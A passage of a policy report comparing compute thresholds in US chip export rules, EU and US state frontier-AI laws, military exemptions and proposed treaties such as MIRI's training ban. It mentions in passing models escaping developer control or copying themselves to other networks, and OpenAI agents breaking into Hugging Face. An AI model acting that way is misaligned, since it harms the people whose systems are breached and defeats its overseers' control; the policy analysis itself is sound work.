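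The rules are more consistent if the aim is to keep China a generation behind. China could then buy H200s under license but could neither buy nor rent the newer B200s. But a rule designed for that would treat the two chips differently, and the November limit counts only their combined TPP. It restricts a customer who rents 800 H200s in Malaysia, even though BIS might let the same customer buy H200s.

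A third explanation is that BIS wants to decide each large transaction itself, since both rules use case-by-case review. That would let officials weigh military risk against sales and diplomacy as circumstances change. It would also mean neither rule contains a settled judgment about how much computing is dangerous.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and WilmerHale takes their authorship as evidence that officials disagreed about issuing it. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang. Huang had been the chip industry's most prominent opponent of the controls until he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month.

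### Reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole. The rule's legal basis is less certain. BIS had advised that providing computing power is a service, not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now treats a change in who uses the chips as a transfer of the chips themselves, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly allows every part of this.

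In Southeast Asia, local data center companies with Chinese customers have the most to lose. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said he expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He also thought the rule would hurt telecom companies and research institutes that want to own their chips, while those renting from American cloud providers would notice it less. A rule against Chinese access may therefore also move business to American companies.

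Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub and said it does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia's second finance minister promised to comply (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The bank CIMB estimated that, at worst, the rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. A few days later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, 2026, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*). Those other investors are the ones who now need licenses to bring chips into Malaysia.

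The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. During trading the day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6 percent, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected the rule to slow Chinese developers and bring more customers to Chinese chip factories. More business for those factories would eventually make American controls less effective.

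The rule came out days before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, as their governments prepared for their first talks on AI safety. The Business Times expected the dispute over chips to affect those talks. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the brokerage eToro, thought the rule might give the United States something to bargain with. American negotiators could offer to relax the limit in return for safety commitments, but they could also offer this in return for rare earth magnets, which China had been shipping more slowly than Washington wanted.

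## European and US state laws that bind developers and leave out the military

American export and investment rules put almost no limits on what developers build at home. Laws in the European Union and three American states, by contrast, place duties on the companies that train the largest models, wherever those companies are based, but leave out much of what militaries do with AI.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

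The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but its compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act classifies some of these models as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of such risks, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation at scale.

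The European Commission's *Article 51* says that a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," which the law presumes if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The commercial chatbot used earlier to illustrate the investment rule would be covered, at 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP. According to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model would cross it, so the notice may be due before the model is finished.

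The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A company that spent 2 x 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient training run and got a mediocre model could submit test results as evidence. A promise that the model was only for homework help would not be enough. The US ban on investment in Chinese AI starts at the same 10^25, but an investor cannot escape it by showing that the model is weak.

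The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold, but the Commission could consider designating it because of its reach.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for models with systemic risk, such as assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Providers also have to protect these models against theft and hacking. The articles in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* let providers show that they comply by following an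 approved code of practice or by satisfying the Commission in some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. However, if the Commission raised it to 10^26, it would have to designate any dangerous models below that level individually.

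### California, New York and Illinois

In 2025, California became the first American state to pass a law on frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53). New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

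All three laws define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so they would not cover the 1.2 x 10^25 chatbot. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

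The states also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

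A second threshold, based on revenue, determines how much a developer must do. Any developer of a frontier model must report safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send officials regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, since a model can cause harm or be stolen before its release.

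The main differences are in timing and enforcement:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | no | yes | yes |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes |
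| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | no | yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most significant difference. An auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be allowed to read unredacted documents. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including following its own framework, so a developer could follow a weak framework and still pass.

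Neither California nor New York lets officials block a model's release because it is dangerous. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. These laws are closer to the reporting duties in Biden's executive order than to a license requirement, so they put little burden on a developer whose model is wrongly flagged as dangerous.

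The state laws also miss some models that could be dangerous. They list biological weapons among the catastrophes they aim to prevent but, unlike Biden's order, set no lower threshold for biological models. Evo 2 falls far short of 10^26 FLOP, and a model that handles only DNA might not be general enough to be covered even above that threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that late amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

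From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier. As in the EU, that could mean raising the threshold even though older models above 10^26 remain as dangerous as before.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925.

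The bill would base duties on what a system can do and replace the three state laws with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but that month's elections gave Democrats control of both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was unclear what form AI legislation would take after the elections, and the states might move faster.

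### How these laws differ from export controls

An American company that trained a model above 10^26 operations and kept it in the United States would not have needed a license under the AI Diffusion Rule. SB 53 applies to that company if people in California can use the model. It applies equally to a French or Chinese company, and Crowell & Moring conclude that the state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. A developer has the same duties whether it wants to cure diseases or sell to armies.

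The laws also cover open-weight models, whereas American export law exempts published weights. The EU excuses providers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. In the three states, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a developer who publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a report. Covering publication makes sense for reducing risk because publication is irreversible. Enforcement is harder when a company has no offices or customers in Europe or the United States. A regulator can demand a report from a developer in Beijing, but people can keep using the copies they already downloaded whether or not the developer responds.

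These laws do little for strategic denial. Suppose a Chinese military unit uses an American frontier model to shut down a power grid, with officers approving each step. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude this one. State law would allow a developer that files all its reports to sell to that unit. Only federal export controls and sanctions restrict such a sale.

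Better security is the main exception. The AI Act requires providers to protect models with systemic risk, and the state laws require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model probably makes theft harder for a rival state's spies too. New York and Illinois also require registered private companies to list anyone who owns 5 percent or more of them, which could reveal a foreign government's stake.

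### When an army uses a civilian model

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies, whether or not the system has been modified.

A targeting system that a defense company builds only for the German army is therefore exempt. A general-purpose model sold to both hospitals and armies is not exempt, because its purpose is not exclusively military. Its provider has to assess the systemic risks and report serious incidents like any other provider, but the Act does not cover an army's use of the model for military purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* adds that if the police start using a system designed for the army, the exemption ends and the police have to make sure the system complies.

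This arrangement leaves a gap if a provider tests its model with safeguards that make it refuse hacking requests and an intelligence agency then runs a version without them. The provider's risk assessment may no longer describe the model the agency is using, and the Act does not require the agency to do a new assessment. The provider has to report serious incidents, but it may never hear about one that happens on a classified network.

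Negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of the talks. A critique on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's top court and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. In counterterrorism, for example, police forces and intelligence agencies may use the same software to look for the same people.

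The American states, by contrast, do not exempt models the military uses, but they exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A company that sells a frontier model to the Pentagon still has to publish its framework, but it doesn't have to plan for harm from the Pentagon's lawful operations. The exclusion covers only the federal government, so a developer can't use it to ignore a foreign army's use of the model.

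The laws are less clear about a model that escapes control during a lawful military operation. A model that evades its user's control is one of the dangers they list, and the user could be an army. But the developer might argue that the operation was lawful federal activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a classified contract forbade a company to disclose an accident, the company might not have to report it to California within 15 days.

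The New York and Illinois laws do not cover government laboratories. Both limit the term "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a federal agency that trained its own 10^26 model would not be a developer. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities and a state-backed computing consortium called Empire AI.

### Whether the military should be exempt

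One argument for exempting military AI is that the EU and California have limited legal authority over armed forces. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and Recital 24 calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI used in war. An American state has little power to supervise the federal government's armed forces. The exemptions therefore don't show that anyone judged military AI to be safe.

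Secrecy is another reason for leaving out the military, since an army that published a risk assessment of its best hacking model would tell its enemies what the model could do. This is a good argument against publishing such assessments, but a weak one against writing them. Companies have secrets too, and the state laws let them remove sensitive details from what they publish, including details that affect national security. Illinois also lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. A government could go further and appoint inspectors with security clearances who report only to ministers and a parliamentary committee.

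Many governments also review whether a new weapon would violate the laws of war, for example because it cannot be aimed at soldiers without also hitting civilians. Commanders have their own reasons to want weapons that obey orders. For a drone that recognizes vehicles, these checks address the most likely harm better than the AI Act's systemic-risk duties would. The drone's model is far too small and specialized for those duties to cover anyway, so exempting it adds almost no risk.

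The argument is weaker for a frontier model. A review under the laws of war checks whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully. It does not necessarily cover whether the model could copy itself to another network or whether a thief could steal its weights. Either could happen as easily in a ministry's data center as in a company's, and a military operator of GPT-6 Astra would face the same risk of unauthorized attacks as a company. The model's safeguards might even be weaker in military use, because an army may need help with hacking that a company would make the model refuse.

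A narrower exemption would cover how an army uses a model, but not how anyone trains or stores it. Defense ministries could keep control over targets and tactics while following the same rules as companies on testing for loss of control, protecting weights and investigating accidents. They would probably object that tests delay new models and let a rival get ahead. That would be a reason to speed up the tests, or seek similar commitments from the rival, before considering whether to drop the tests.

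Without such rules, the limits on military use depend on contracts. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. SB 53 was already in force in California, where Anthropic is based, but it didn't resolve the dispute. If a company refuses to sell, a defense ministry can look for a less demanding supplier or train its own model.

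### Regulating the company instead of the model

Laws can also decide whom to regulate by a feature of the company, as the $500 million revenue threshold does. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks. The duties would depend on a feature such as the company's spending on AI research and development, and would apply to its work as a whole.

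This would solve some of the problems with counting compute. A company would still be covered if it distilled its largest model into one that fell below 10^26 operations, or if better methods, rather than a larger training run, made its next model dangerous. Regulators could also look at how the company protects its weights and uses unreleased models, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold.

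The state laws do this only in part, since a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Revenue is also a questionable measure. Heim and Koessler optimistically estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation run costs about $70 million, which a startup could raise from investors before it had sold anything. In California, that startup would have to publish its model's release date and supported languages, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Research spending would be a better measure because it would include spending funded by investors.

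A rule based on any measure of size would still exclude the universities and small companies that build biological and chemical design models. To cover them, a government would need a separate rule based on the data or the type of model. A size-based rule would also exclude military laboratories unless the law expressly included government bodies.

The size of domestic developers matters little for strategic denial. Export officials already regulate by entity, but they look at who the customer is and where its parent company is headquartered, so a small Chinese drone maker may concern them more than a large Chinese shopping site.

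## Proposed treaties that would set one ceiling for every country

Several researchers have proposed treaties that would go further than the European and state laws by applying one limit on training compute to rivals, allies and domestic companies. The most detailed is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the danger of AI escaping human control.

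### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress, possibly for decades, toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt.

The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance; smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models, many of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but any further training run on them could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

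To get approval, a developer would have to show its training code and data to the coalition's technical staff and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and agree in writing, so either country could block the run.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, compared with 12 million in the November rule on remote access. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

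The draft would also ban research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, because such methods would let developers do more under the same ceiling. It would still allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks. The technical staff could exempt some specialized models, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars, from the 10^24 ban, but the United States or China could veto an exemption.

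### Why the ceiling is so low

MIRI's proposed treaty would set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that ceiling.

Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and partly to allow for better algorithms. They assume algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about four years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a gain equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

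Hidden chips are another reason to set the ceiling low. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They think intelligence agencies could find a data center with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be very hard to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A ceiling far below the level at which models become dangerous would give inspectors time to notice cheating before it produced a dangerous model, whereas a little cheating would be enough to build one if the ceiling were just below that level.

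Other proposals also set low thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a day. Member countries would review the threshold at least once a year. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP altogether.

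### A threshold that triggers an audit

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals and recommended a conditional treaty without a fixed compute threshold. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. Developers of models above it would have to let public bodies test those models during training, and governments would pause a model's development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

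A false alarm would therefore subject a developer to an audit, whereas under the MIRI draft the developer would have to give up the model. But a conditional treaty relies on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature, and a model can become dangerous before anyone tests it. Scher and colleagues prefer a ban for this reason.

Countries would also have to trust one another's tests. An institute may only be able to examine the secret details of models developed in its own country, so the United States might have to accept a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese military model. China did not yet have an official national institute of this kind when Scholefield and colleagues wrote.

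### What a common ceiling would do for each aim

The table below applies the MIRI draft to models and training runs discussed earlier, as if they had started after the treaty took effect.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT's military fine-tuning | about 4 x 10^18 | no approval needed |
| Face recognition (ArcFace) | about 7 x 10^18 | no approval needed |
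| Warship-component recognition | up to about 3 x 10^19 | no approval needed |
| The Llama model behind ChatBIT | 7.8 x 10^22 | approval needed |
| Protein model (xTrimoPGLM-100B) | 6 x 10^23 | approval needed |
| DNA model (Evo 2) | about 2.2 x 10^24 | banned unless exempted |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 x 10^24 | banned |
| A model at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | banned |

The ceiling would stop both countries from training larger models for planning campaigns or attacking networks, but it would not affect the small models that guide drones or recognize faces. An army could also fine-tune an existing open-weight model without permission.

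Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up America's technological lead. The United States would eventually lose its main way of staying ahead, which is to train larger models. The lead might not disappear at once, because countries could keep running the models they already had. The United States could keep using GPT-6 Astra, for example, while China could not train an equivalent if it did not already have one. Chinese negotiators might therefore object that a common ceiling would keep China in second place.

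The ceiling would do most to reduce dangers that do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues focused on training because in 2025 they thought running existing models posed little risk of bringing superintelligence closer. They acknowledged that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Ten months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. If that rating is right, a treaty that limited only training might already be too late to prevent the danger from hacking.

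The MIRI draft covers biology better than a 10^26 threshold would. Inspectors would see the training data of any protein or DNA model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, so they could check it for dangerous viruses. They would not review smaller models.

### Selling chips to a country under inspection

A common ceiling is difficult to combine with export rules that sort countries into tiers. Suppose the United States and China signed the MIRI treaty but the United States kept its chip controls. China would have to tell American inspectors where its large clusters were, yet it still could not freely buy chips for uses the treaty allowed, such as running existing models. American officials could also use the chip register to see how well their export controls were working. China would therefore gain less from cooperating and have a reason to hide chips.

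If the United States dropped the controls instead, it would lose leverage, because China could buy chips in large numbers and then leave the treaty. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, so a threat to stop selling chips would come too late.

The best reply is that a country's access to chips could depend on whether it accepts inspection, regardless of whether it is an ally. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also lists export controls as one way to enforce a worldwide limit on training. China would then be able to buy chips only while it admitted inspectors.

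Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States would keep some leverage over China even after chip sales began. Sales of chipmaking equipment would require both countries' consent, so the United States could still block equipment for Chinese factories. The draft requires this because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would allow other countries to sabotage its data centers or, as a last resort, bomb them.

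These penalties might not be enough. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, and China would be far harder to coerce. China might also doubt that the supply of chips would continue, since the United States loosened its controls in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. Conditional access also still requires a government willing to give up its lead for safety.

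### Inspecting military data centers

The MIRI draft does not exempt armed forces. If the Pentagon wanted to use 10^23 FLOP to train a model on intelligence reports, it would need written approval from a Chinese inspector at the site, and it would have to let the coalition's technical staff examine the data. It is hard to imagine either country's military agreeing to this.

Scher and colleagues suggest giving foreign inspectors less physical access to data centers that are sensitive for national security and automating more of the monitoring. This would make the treaty easier for armies to accept, but Scher and colleagues worry that other members might find it unfair.

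The monitoring technology may not be ready either. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably defeat today's remote monitoring, and that chips that can resist covert government tampering are two to five years away. Until then, they say, inspectors would probably have to stay on site or owners would have to switch their chips off. An army would therefore wait years for the lighter treatment.

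Secret sites are a bigger problem. A member could request a challenge inspection, in which the host country would have to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. But every member of the coalition's executive council would have to agree, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own bases. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

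Scher and colleagues accept that countries may be unable to gather intelligence on projects inside a rival's military facilities. They would rely partly on whistleblowers, who would get asylum from other member countries, and on records of chip sales, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips through suppliers that investigators can trace.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some monitoring of military production in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories and weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left, but could not go inside. A data center is harder to check from outside, because its power use and heat give some clues about what the chips are doing, but probably not enough to rule out a forbidden training run.

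### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. Scholefield and colleagues thought people might act only after AI had caused concrete harm. Some researchers cited in their review, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, considered a binding treaty unrealistic for now and preferred voluntary agreements.

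In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The White House's name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is not evidence that they cover a ban on the superintelligence that worries MIRI.

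The White House did not specify when the US-China channel for communicating about AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

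The announced agenda does not include a limit on training compute, a register of chips or inspections. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the governments to need a threshold for which incidents to report to each other. That threshold would probably depend on what an AI system had done, such as breaking into websites in the other country, rather than on its training compute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

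Scher and colleagues see hotlines as an early step toward their treaty. Later, the United States and China would tell each other about training runs above an agreed size, and they would negotiate a ceiling only after that. This would give the two countries their first shared compute threshold without requiring either to stop training. But the United States has not paused its policy of denial for the talks. BIS brought its rule on remote access to chips into force about a week after Bessent's speech.
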